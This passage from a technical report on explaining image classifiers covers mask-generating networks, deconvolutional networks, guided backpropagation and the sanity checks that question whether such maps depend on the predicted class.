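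The generator is a *U-Net*, which shrinks an image to a coarse summary and then enlarges it while reusing the finer details. It also receives the class to explain. At first it masked the dominant object whatever the class, so Dabkowski and Gal gave it a wrong class 30 percent of the time and trained it to leave the mask empty in those cases. They also randomly varied the filling to make adversarial masks harder to learn.

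The trained generator produces more than 100 masks per second, but training it first takes a lot of computation. Each pass over the 250,000 images requires up to 500,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier, about as many as 1,700 searches of 300 steps each. Dabkowski and Gal trained separate generators for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all convolutional. They drew a box around each mask and counted an error if this box overlapped too little with the hand-drawn box around the object. On GoogLeNet the error rate was 36.9 percent, compared with 43.1 percent for Fong and Vedaldi's search and 46.3 percent for a fixed box in the centre of the image.

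Better boxes may partly reflect what the generator has learned about objects. Its encoder is a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet images, so it can find a dog whether or not the classifier relied on the whole dog. Dabkowski and Gal trained another generator from scratch on the small images of CIFAR-10 and still got clear masks, so pretraining can't be the only source of clear masks. But even without pretraining, a generator can learn where objects usually are.

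*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a map generator directly on insertion and deletion scores. These scores depend on sorting regions by importance, and a sort has no useful gradient because the order changes in jumps. The method therefore uses a soft sort, in which each region can partly occupy several ranks. During training it ranks the cells of grids between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28, partly because ranking single pixels would let the generator exploit fine artefacts.

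The main results concern two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. On ViT-B/16, a single pass gave a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611. The best competing scores were 0.142 and 0.638, both from a method that took about 70 times as long. Three further gradient steps on each image improved the scores to 0.122 and 0.649. Training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs, and each new classifier needs its own generator.

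On ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network, the generator had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.174 against 0.275) but a worse insertion score (0.591 against 0.627), and the extra steps did not close the insertion gap. All the competing methods in this test weight a late layer's feature maps, so the test does not show whether the generator beats occlusion, RISE or a mask search on convolutional networks. The generator also has an advantage because it was trained on the same scores used to evaluate it.

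A trained generator can also become out of date if the classifier changes. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a ViT-B/16 to associate a white circle with "sunglasses" but kept the generator trained for the original network. The generator's map marked the usual features of the class, and moved to the circle only after extra gradient steps on the new network. A modified classifier therefore needs either a retrained generator or refinement of each map.

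Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train the mask generator and the classifier together. A U-Net chooses which parts of the image to keep, noise with the same average and spread as the image replaces the rest, and the convolutional network ResNet-18 classifies both the masked and the intact image. A penalty pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. Without it, the mask kept almost everything. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 was right 70.2 percent of the time. The jointly trained one was right 69.8 percent of the time on intact images and 68.0 percent on masked ones. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, from 75.5 percent to 67.0 percent with masks.

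On 500 ImageNet photographs, these masks had an insertion score of 57.5 percent and a deletion score of 16.0 percent. Occlusion scored 57.2 and 18.7 percent on the same classifier, so the difference in insertion is negligible. The masks kept about half of the image on average. They are not specific to a class, so they cannot separate the evidence for a dog from the evidence for a ball in the same photograph.

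Formby and colleagues argue that the visible region must be sufficient because the classifier makes its masked prediction from nothing else. But the classifier also receives the outline of the mask, so only the masked image as a whole must be sufficient. The generator has the entire photograph as input, so it could encode the class in the shape of the mask, and a classifier trained alongside it could learn to predict the class from that shape. Keeping the outline and replacing the content inside it would test this. The method also explains only classifiers trained in this way, not ones that already exist.

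## How does a deconvolutional network turn an activation into an image?

A deconvolutional network, or *deconvnet*, traces one activation back to the pixels. It leaves the photograph intact, whereas occlusion, sampling and mask search all hide parts of it. It usually starts from a single number in a feature map instead of a class score. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus proposed deconvnets in 2011 as a way to learn features without labels. Zeiler and Fergus later used one to examine a classifier by running the classifier's own filters backwards, without any new training.

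### From one activation back to the pixels

Making a picture takes six steps.

1. Run the network on the image. At each max-pooling layer, record where in each window the largest value was. These records are the *switches*.
2. Choose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. *Unpool*: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros everywhere else.
4. *Rectify*: set negative values to zero.
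5. *Filter*: multiply the filter's weights by each remaining value, write the results into the window that the filter covered on the forward pass, and add them up where windows overlap.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out step 3 where there is no pooling, until the result is an image.

We can do this by hand for the nine-pixel network from the start of the report. Its largest response was 2, in the lower left window, so the switch records that position. Unpooling puts the 2 back there, and rectifying leaves it unchanged. Filtering multiplies the weights (−1 in the left column, +1 in the right) by 2 and writes the results into the lower left window.

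| Image | Deconvnet picture |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −2, 2, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0.5 | −2, 2, 0 |

The picture shows a step from dark to bright where the image has one. The shape of the step comes entirely from the filter, and the image determines only the step's position and strength. If the centre pixel were black, the upper right window would have the largest response, 1.5, and the deconvnet would produce the same step there with the values −1.5 and 1.5.

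In a deep network, the switches at several pooling layers determine where the pieces of the pattern go. According to Zeiler and Fergus, this is why the projection of a single activation resembles a small piece of the original photograph. They also note the general shortcoming that each picture shows one activation, not the joint activity of a layer.

### Why this does not undo the convolution

Convolution is linear, so one can write it as multiplication by a matrix M. In the nine-pixel network, M has four rows, one for each window, and nine columns, one for each pixel. *MatConvNet* (2014), the manual of a software library, defines "convolution transpose" as multiplication by Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns swapped. Step 5 performs this multiplication. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes the operation as going from the shape of a convolution's output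 back to the shape of its input, while keeping connections compatible with that convolution. The operation restores the input's shape but generally not its values.

Running the filter over the deconvnet picture gives responses of 4 and −2 in the top row and 8 and −4 in the bottom row. If the deconvnet were a true inverse, the result would be the feature map it started from, which had a 2 at the lower left and zeros elsewhere. The 8 is 2 times the sum of the squared weights, and the other three responses appear because the windows overlap.

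No method could recover this image from its feature map alone. Adding 0.1 to every pixel leaves the feature map unchanged, because the filter's weights add up to zero. ReLU and pooling then discard more information.

The name "deconvolution" is inaccurate because the operation does not compute a true inverse, according to the documentation of PyTorch's *ConvTranspose2d*, a common implementation. The name better fits methods for restoring blurred photographs. *Reverse Convolution and Its Applications to Image Restoration* (2025) gives the example of Wiener deconvolution, which estimates the sharp image by inverse filtering when the blur is known. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in the first version of their paper that the deconvnet uses transposed filters to "invert" the convolution, but changed this to "approximately invert" in the published version.

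### The same as the gradient, except at the ReLU

PyTorch's documentation also describes transposed convolution as the gradient of convolution with respect to its input. Simonyan and colleagues compared the other layers in the same way to find out how a deconvnet differs from ordinary gradient backpropagation. In the table, X is a layer's input on the forward pass, and R is the signal passed back to it from the layer above.

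| Layer | Gradient sends back | Deconvnet sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | R convolved with the flipped filter | The same |
| Max pooling | R, to the position of the maximum | The same |
| ReLU | R where X is positive, otherwise 0 | R where R is positive, otherwise 0 |

A small change in one pixel changes each response in proportion to the weight that connects them. The derivative for that pixel is the sum of the signals from all the windows that contain it, each multiplied by the pixel's weight in that window. A pixel at the lower right of one window is at the upper left of another, so the sum uses the filter's weights in reverse order, which is why the filter appears flipped.

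In max pooling, only the largest value in a window affects the output. The output's derivative is 1 with respect to that value and 0 with respect to the others, so computing the gradient requires the same positions that the switches record.

At a ReLU, a small change passes through if the input is positive and has no effect if it is negative. The gradient therefore depends on the sign of X. The deconvnet ignores X and looks at the sign of R instead. *Guided backpropagation*, a later method, lets a signal through only if both are positive. The three rules give different results for the same four units:

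| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU (X) | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Backward signal (R) | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was active, but its negative signal means that more activity there would lower the chosen activation. Of the three methods, only the gradient keeps this information. For example, if a unit that detects sky suppresses a feature map that responds to grass, the deconvnet picture does not show the suppression.

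Unit 3 is more troubling because the deconvnet passes on its signal at full strength, even though the unit was inactive and so contributed nothing to the chosen activation. The picture can then include a pattern that the network did not detect in the photograph.

Zeiler and Fergus justify their rule on the grounds that feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so their reconstructions should not be negative either. This makes a reconstruction resemble a feature map, but it doesn't show that the rule traces what caused the activation. They also tried the gradient's rule and report that the pictures were "significantly less clear", so they seem to have chosen their rule at least partly for how the pictures look.

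The one other difference from the gradient is that their deconvnet skips the layers that normalise contrast. Mahendran and Vedaldi found in *Salient deconvolutional networks* that skipping them has little effect on the pictures.

### Nine activations and a patch of grass

Zeiler and Fergus used the method to find out what individual feature maps respond to. They ran the ImageNet validation images through their network, took the nine strongest activations of a feature map, and projected each one separately. They showed the projections next to the corresponding patches of the photographs. Given the sizes and strides of the filters and pooling windows, an activation in layer 5 depends on at most 139 by 139 pixels.

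The projections became more complex from layer to layer. In layer 2 they showed corners and combinations of edges and colours, and in layer 3 they showed text and textures such as mesh. Some feature maps in layer 4 responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some in layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards or dogs, in different poses.

For one feature map in layer 5, the nine patches seemed to have little in common. The projections showed the grass in the background rather than the objects in front. This was useful because someone who saw only the patches would probably have looked for a similarity between the objects. But Zeiler and Fergus do not report the easy test of covering the grass to see whether the feature map's activity fell.

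Nine activations are also a very small sample. A feature map in layer 5 has 13 by 13 positions before pooling, so 50,000 validation images produce about 8.5 million activations. The nine strongest are roughly one in a million of these. A feature map whose strongest responses are all to grass may respond moderately to many other things.

They also projected the strongest activation of selected feature maps at eight points during training. The lower layers settled within a few *epochs*, or passes through the training images, but the upper layers took 40 to 50. A projection sometimes changed abruptly because a different photograph now produced the strongest activation.

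### How the pictures led to a better network

Zeiler and Fergus applied the same method to AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first layer used filters of 11 by 11 pixels, moved across the image 4 pixels at a time. Many of these filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, and few to anything in between. The projections from the second layer contained *aliasing* artefacts, false patterns that arise when a network samples an image too coarsely.

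For example, an image might contain stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. A filter that moves 4 pixels at a time lands on a different point in the cycle at each step, and returns to the same point only after five steps, or 20 pixels. Some stripes four times as wide would produce the same responses, so later layers cannot distinguish the two patterns. A filter that moves 2 pixels at a time takes more than two samples per cycle, which is enough to distinguish them.

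Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The artefacts disappeared from the second-layer projections, and the new network classified images more accurately:

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Their copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Their revised network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. The improvement is not a very good measure of the deconvnet's value, because two changes to the network could each account for part of it. The revised network had full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had only some of them because its designers had split it between two graphics processors. Halving the stride also made the first layer compute about four times as many responses.

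Part of the diagnosis also didn't require the deconvnet. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so their weights can be displayed as small images. The deconvnet was useful for the second layer, whose weights apply to feature maps and are hard to interpret directly.

### Checking the projections by occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus used the grey square from their occlusion experiments to check whether the projections showed what the feature maps responded to. For each of three test images, they chose the layer 5 feature map with the strongest response and projected it to the pixels. They then slid the square across the image and recorded the map's total activity for each position of the square. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. In the photograph of the Pomeranian, for example, the projection showed the dog's face, and covering the face reduced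 the activity.

This test is useful because it compares the backward pass with an actual change to the image. Zeiler and Fergus also moved the square over the rest of the photograph, which shows that the drop in activity depends on where the square is. They conclude that the test validates their other projections too, but this goes too far because they tested only three feature maps. All three came from the top convolutional layer, and each was the map that responded most strongly to its image, while the other projections come from several layers.

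The test also checks where the pattern is, but not whether the projection shows it correctly. A picture that marked the dog's face with a plain circle would pass just as well as one that showed its eyes and nose. A stricter test could keep the square in place and remove only some of the details in the projection, such as the eyes.

### When there are no switches

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network that uses convolutions with a stride of 2 instead of max pooling, so it has no switches to record. It had about a sixth as many parameters as AlexNet, and its top-1 error on ImageNet was close to AlexNet's, at 41.2 percent compared with 40.7 percent.

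Springenberg and colleagues thought a deconvnet without switches could show what a unit has learned in general, because its output doesn't depend on a particular photograph. The method worked for the first three layers but produced no sharp, recognisable structure in higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues explain that units in higher layers respond to many different versions of a pattern, so no single image represents what activates them. For instance, a unit might detect dogs' faces from several angles.

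The rules of the backward pass also explain the failure. Transposed filtering uses nothing from the forward pass, and the deconvnet's ReLU rule depends only on the backward signal. Without switches, the photograph affects only the strength of the starting activation. The deconvnet therefore produces the same image, apart from its brightness, for every photograph that activates the chosen unit.

Switches also partly correct the problem with inactive units. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, point out that when pooling follows a ReLU, the maximum in a window is usually an active unit. Unpooling then sends the signal mostly to active units, much as guided backpropagation does. This works less well when fewer units are active. If units are active independently of one another, 1 in 512 windows of 3 by 3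 contains no active unit when half the units are active, but 39 percent contain none when only a tenth are. The deconvnet can still send a signal into those windows. In Zeiler and Fergus' network, layers 3 and 4 have no pooling, so no switches correct the signal there.

Springenberg and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation to make the result depend on the photograph again. Its ReLU rule passes signals back only through units that were active on the forward pass, so the pattern of active units replaces the switches. Like the deconvnet, it also discards negative signals, which come from units that would lower the activation under study. The result isn't a true gradient either, since it leaves out those units' influence.

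To compare the methods on one network, they replaced the stride of 2 with 2 by 2 max pooling after training, which gave them switches to record. Guided backpropagation produced much sharper pictures of the highest layers than the deconvnet or the plain gradient, and worked equally well with and without switches. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the deconvnet, because the network had been trained without pooling. They therefore repeated it on CaffeNet, which was trained with max pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. They judged the results by eye on a few images, and a cleaner picture does not necessarily depend more on the selected class.

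To separate the effects of the different rules, Mahendran and Vedaldi made pictures of a trilobite with all eight combinations of three choices: whether to use the switches or unpool to the centre of each window, whether to block inactive units, and whether to discard negative signals. Discarding negative signals was necessary for clear edges. Blocking inactive units made the pictures considerably sharper, while the switches improved them only slightly. Guided backpropagation's rule without switches arguably gave a crisper picture than the deconvnet did with them. Their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than those Zeiler and Fergus had published, possibly because Zeiler and Fergus used a modified AlexNet, but Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain a copy to check.

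In another experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the first network's output, with the switches, the record of active units, or both as extra information. The reconstruction error was 36 percent lower with the switches than with the record of active units. With both, it was 15 percent lower than with the switches alone. The switches therefore seem to hold more information about the photograph, even though they contribute less to the sharpness of the pictures. One possible reason is that a trained network can learn how best to use the switches, while the backward pass uses them only to place each value.

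## Do deconvolution images show why the network decided as it did?

Zeiler and Fergus designed the deconvnet to show which pattern in an image caused a given activation. Researchers have also used it to explain classifications, by starting the backward pass from the logit of a class such as "dog" and reading the resulting picture as a map of the evidence for that class. Most of the experiments count against this reading. The pictures depend on the photograph and the network's convolutional layers, but they barely change when the backward pass starts from a different class.

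### No criterion links the picture to the score

Samek, Binder and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) that no theoretical criterion connects the values in a deconvolution picture to the network's output. An occlusion value of 0.6 means that covering the region lowers the class score by 0.6, but a deconvolution value has no such meaning. One reason is that the backward pass discards negative signals, including the evidence against the class. Another is that it does not normalise the signals in each layer, so a few large ones can dominate the picture.

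Suppose the logit for "dog" is 3a − 2b, where a and b are the activations of two features. At the next ReLU, the deconvnet passes on the signal for a and drops the signal for b. When a is 1, the logit is 3 if b is 0 and 1 if b is 1. With the same switches, the deconvnet produces the same picture in both cases, apart from overall brightness.

Samek and colleagues compared the deconvnet with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which they had helped to develop. LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer so that the shares add up to the score. They applied both methods to a network trained on handwritten digits. When a digit was slightly rotated, the LRP map rotated with it, but the deconvnet map did not adapt, because the network had no pooling layers and therefore no switches.

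Such a picture shows at best what usually distinguishes a class. Samek and colleagues give the example of bicycles, which usually can be identified by their wheels and handlebars. If those parts aren't visible in a particular photograph, a picture of wheels doesn't explain how the network recognised the bicycle. It may have relied on the cyclist instead.

Both methods were also used to explain the network's output for the class "9" on images of a 3. LRP marked the gap at the upper left, where a 9 has a stroke that closes the loop, as evidence against "9". The deconvnet could not show this because it drops negative signals.

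A network without pooling is an unfavourable test of deconvolution, since Zeiler and Fergus designed the method for networks with max pooling. On larger image classifiers, Samek and colleagues found that deconvolution maps ranked regions better than chance, though worse than LRP. The maps therefore contain some information about what matters to the score, though no formula specifies how much.

### Why the picture may be a copy of the photograph

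In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote that the meaning of deconvolution pictures was not entirely clear because the method is heuristic. Nie and colleagues cite them among those who had noticed that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce almost the same picture for every class, and argue that this happens because both methods partly reconstruct the input image.

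The argument starts with a small, untrained network. It has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random weights that combines the filter responses into class logits.

1. Each filter gives a response to each small patch of the image, and the ReLU keeps only the positive responses.
2. On the way back, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded positively to a patch and have a positive weight for the chosen class.
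3. A random filter that responds positively to a patch resembles it slightly. In all other respects it is random.
4. When many such filters are added up, the random parts cancel and the resemblance remains, so the sum looks like the patch. All the patches together look like the image.

The class affects only which filters take part, and with enough filters any random half of them gives about the same sum.

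A patch of two pixels, 0.8 and 0.6, can show how the methods differ. Suppose the network has two copies of each of four filters, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), one with a class weight of +1 and the other with −1. Only (1, 0) and (0, 1) respond positively to the patch.

| Method | What it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Active filters with a positive class weight | (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) |
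| Gradient | All active filters, multiplied by their class weights | (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet | All filters with a positive class weight, active or not | (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (−1, 0) + (0, −1) = (0, 0) |

The result (1, 1) is roughly proportional to the patch, and adding filters in more directions would bring it closer. Reversing the sign of every class weight would not change the result. With random weights, the gradient and the deconvnet do not cancel exactly, so they produce noise.

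With unlimited filters, guided backpropagation would return a copy of the image with its local contrast evened out, rather than the image itself. The average of the active filters depends on the pattern in a patch but not on its strength, so faint patches come back as strongly as bright ones.

Small filters make this copying easy. Nie and colleagues estimate that the number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each filter. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and they estimate that at most a few thousand such filters are needed for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit has a weight for every pixel value, so copying needs far more units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, guided backpropagation gave a worse picture on such a network than on a convolutional one with 64 filters.

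With max pooling, the deconvnet produces a picture instead of noise, because the switches send the signal mostly to active units. In the example above, the deconvnet would then add up only (1, 0) and (0, 1), as guided backpropagation does. The match is imperfect because pooling sometimes selects an inactive unit and often leaves out active ones. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch causes the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

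They confirmed these predictions on one photograph of a tabby cat. On a random network with 256 filters and no pooling, only guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture. Adding a max-pooling layer made the deconvnet's picture recognisable too. On VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail while the gradient remained noise.

### From random networks to trained ones

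Only the first part of this argument rests on theorems.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation returns the image in a small random network | Theorem, for a large number of filters |
| The gradient and the deconvnet return noise in the same network | Theorem, for a large number of filters |
| With max pooling, the deconvnet behaves like guided backpropagation | Approximation |
| The same holds in deep random networks | Approximation |
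| Trained networks return a filtered copy that hardly depends on the class | Approximation and experiments |

In their acknowledgements, Nie and colleagues credit Leon Sixt with finding an error in the proof of their first theorem. Zheng, Sang and Xu later proved a similar result under weaker assumptions, in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025).

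Nie and colleagues argue that the filters of a trained network no longer point in all directions. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, for instance, so patches without edges disappear from the deconvolution image. Higher layers remove more, leaving a partial copy of the photograph.

The explanation of why this copy does not depend on the class is weaker. They plotted the distribution of weights for two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. Because the two distributions looked alike, they concluded that the backward pass gives almost the same picture from any unit in that layer. But two units with the same distribution of weights can respond to different things. For example, weights of 1, 0 and −1 on three features have the same distribution as weights of −1, 0 and 1, although the two units prefer opposite patterns. The claim about trained networks therefore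 depends mainly on experiments.

In the largest of these, Nie and colleagues chose two random classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, made a map for each class and measured the distance between the maps using squared pixel differences. On the trained VGG-16, the average distance was much smaller for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation than for the gradient. The deconvnet's maps differed slightly more than those of guided backpropagation.

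This is good evidence that the first two methods largely ignore the class. It does not show that the gradient explains the class well, because the distance only measures how much the map changes. The gradient's maps also differed greatly on the random VGG-16, whose classes mean nothing.

They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures barely changed, so they cannot explain why the network gave one answer rather than the other. The gradient map changed considerably, but gradients are noisy and may also change when the label does not. A useful comparison would have been random noise of the same strength that left the label at "panda".

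To find out which layers shape the image that guided backpropagation produces, Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 its trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights above it. The image left out more of the photograph as more convolutional layers had trained weights. Once all five groups of convolutional layers had at least some trained weights, training the fully connected layers made almost no difference to the image, even though these layers combine the features into a class.

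The trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the photograph remain visible in the pictures, and the network's decision uses the output of those layers, so Nie and colleagues go too far in concluding that the pictures are in principle unrelated to the decision. Zeiler and Fergus's feature map that responded to grass is also hard to explain as mere copying, because its projections showed the grass and left out the objects in front. Those projections started from a unit in a convolutional layer, though, while most of the evidence that the pictures are insensitive to class comes from pictures that start at a class logit.

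### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for any method of making saliency maps. In the first, they replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down until no learned weights remain. At each stage, they make a new map and compare it with the original. They also randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the randomised layers had learned.

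In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network can only guess on new images, because it has learned no real connection between images and classes. A useful method should give different maps for this network and for one trained on the correct labels.

They measured the similarity of maps in several ways, including rank correlation and the *structural similarity index*, which compares local patterns of brightness and is 1 for identical images. They tested Inception-v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on images of digits and clothing.

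Gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps did not change in the first test, no matter how many layers were random. They changed visibly in the second test but still marked most of the digit, so a person might well have accepted them as explanations. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to those of guided backpropagation.

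In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed that part of the first result came from a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which kept guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. This correction agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that the early layers strongly affect the picture. The maps still don't explain why the network chose a class, because they stayed identical when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16.

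Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet, but Sixt and colleagues did, using 200 images for each network. They found that its maps, too, hardly depended on the weights of the later layers. They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. Methods that failed the weight test gave almost identical maps for both classes, with a structural similarity very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

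The outcome can also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They compared the maps by eye for 15 detections and gave higher scores for greater sensitivity to the change. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN.

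Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods give the same result on it. The guided backpropagation maps were noisy, like gradient maps, and changed when the weights did, which fits Nie and colleagues' explanation well. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet also differs from the gradient only at ReLUs, so its maps should change with the weights on such a network too.

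### A related failure with a proof

Sixt and colleagues proved that, in a deep enough network, some other backward methods produce almost the same map for every class, apart from its scale. These methods, which include one version of LRP, use the *z⁺ rule*, which gives each unit credit in proportion to its positive contribution to the layer above. At each layer, the rule multiplies the signal being passed back by a matrix with no negative numbers. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of *rank 1*, which turns every signal into a multiple of the same one.

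Suppose the backward signal has two components and every layer multiplies it by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The signals for "dog" and "sheep" start with nothing in common. The last column of the table gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 when one signal is a positive multiple of the other.

| Layers passed | Signal from "dog" | Signal from "sheep" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
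| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 14, 13 | 13, 14 | 0.997 |

After three layers, the class makes almost no difference to the signal except its strength, and rescaling the map for display removes that too.

The theorem does not cover the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, because their filters contain negative weights and the ReLU on the backward pass prevents any fixed matrix from describing that pass. Sixt and colleagues attribute the failure of these two methods to a different cause and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory. They add that occlusion, LIME and Shapley estimates do not have the convergence problem because they change only the network's input.

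They also suggest why researchers took so long to notice this. Most photographs in the standard data sets show one kind of object, so a map that marks the object looks right whether or not it depends on the class. For a photograph of a Persian cat and a spaniel, the z⁺ rule produced practically the same map for both animals.

### Is the randomisation test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' choice of images could explain their results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map should mark it and a map for a random network may mark it too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly.

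They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a network with random weights. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, and both were 99 percent accurate. The guided backpropagation maps marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

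Yona and Greenfeld also placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from one group of classes, which included espresso, and never from the baboon's group. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network. They conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

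Their examples, which they judged by eye, show that guided backpropagation can reveal something about what a network has learned. But they compared different networks, whereas Nie and colleagues compared different classes in the same network. Both results can be true if the map depends on the convolutional layers and not on the class. A network trained on the pairs can learn to filter out baboons in its early layers, because baboons never affect the label. An ordinary classifier has to recognise both baboons and espresso, so its map for "espresso" may well show both.

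In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues criticise randomising layers from the top down. They point out, according to Zheng and colleagues' summary, that this order is likely to preserve the scale of the activations, so large activations keep contributing strongly. They also found that the randomisation test ranks methods differently from tests that remove important pixels. Randomising the top layer leaves all the activations below it intact, so one should expect a map to keep some of its structure.

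That is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But it does little to defend guided backpropagation on VGG-16, where the map stayed identical. The last layer determines the predicted class, so a map that does not depend on that layer cannot explain why the network predicted one class rather than another. Five of the paper's six authors had helped to develop LRP, some versions of which fail the randomisation test, although this does not make their argument wrong.

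### Input information instead of scores

Zheng and colleagues think that both critics and users have misread these maps. In their view, guided backpropagation and similar methods show what information in the image the network uses, not how important each pixel is. A good map would then resemble the image, except for whatever the network ignores.

They measure the resemblance between the map and the image by cosine similarity, which they call *input alignment*. Their theory covers *negative filtering rules*, which start from the gradient's backward pass and remove terms to bring the signal closer to the layer's activations. They prove that with enough random filters in one hidden layer, such a rule approximately returns the image. Their proof holds for any random filters that favour no direction, whereas Nie and colleagues' proof assumes that the filters follow a bell curve.

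A second theorem concerns deeper networks. If the signal arriving at a layer already matches that layer's activations, the resulting map resembles the image more closely than if the signal were random. Each layer can therefore improve the match for the next, and random weights in the top layers do not prevent this. This would explain why randomisation changes the maps so little. The theorem assumes that the filters have equal length and are at right angles to one another, which was approximately true for a random VGG-16 but less so for a trained one.

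To test the theory, they set most of the top layers' weights to zero instead of randomising them. In a fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25 percent of the inputs. The maps then lost much of their content, as they had predicted. So the maps do respond to some changes in the top layers, but deleting nearly all the weights is so drastic that it shows little about whether a map depends on the class.

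Another experiment challenges Binder and colleagues' explanation. Zheng and colleagues made one set of maps from only the largest 10 percent of a layer's activations, and another from only the smallest 10 percent of its positive activations. The two sets were nearly the same for the higher layers, so the effect does not seem to require large activations.

Zheng and colleagues also fed the maps back into the network as images, using a ResNet-18 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They compared how the last layer's features contributed to the decision for the map and for the original image. When the contributions were similar, the network's original prediction was more often correct. Dissimilar contributions could therefore be a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong. But a map that only copies the image will often produce similar contributions too, so the experiment doesn't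 show that the map picked out what mattered.

The claim that the maps show what the network *uses* also seems too strong. Given a photograph of a dog with a ball, the convolutional layers may pass on information about both, and the last layer may give the ball no weight when it computes the logit for "dog". A map that includes both shows what information reached the last layers, but not which part supported "dog".

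The theory does not cover the deconvnet. A negative filtering rule keeps the gradient's step of blocking inactive units and then removes further terms, but the deconvnet leaves that step out. The four ReLU units used earlier to compare the backward rules show why this matters. Their inputs were 1, 2, −1 and −2, and the backward signals were 2, −1, 3 and −4. To find out how well a rule matches the activations of the layer below, we multiply each input by the signal that the rule passes on and add up the products:

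| Rule | Signals passed on | Match with the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, −1, 0, 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Deconvnet | 2, 0, 3, 0 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

A negative filtering rule must score higher than the gradient whenever it removes something. Guided backpropagation scores higher here, but the deconvnet scores lower because it passes the signal of 3 through an inactive unit. With max pooling after the ReLU, the switches would usually block that signal, so the theory may hold approximately for such layers, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

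## How can a map be scored when the right answer is unknown?

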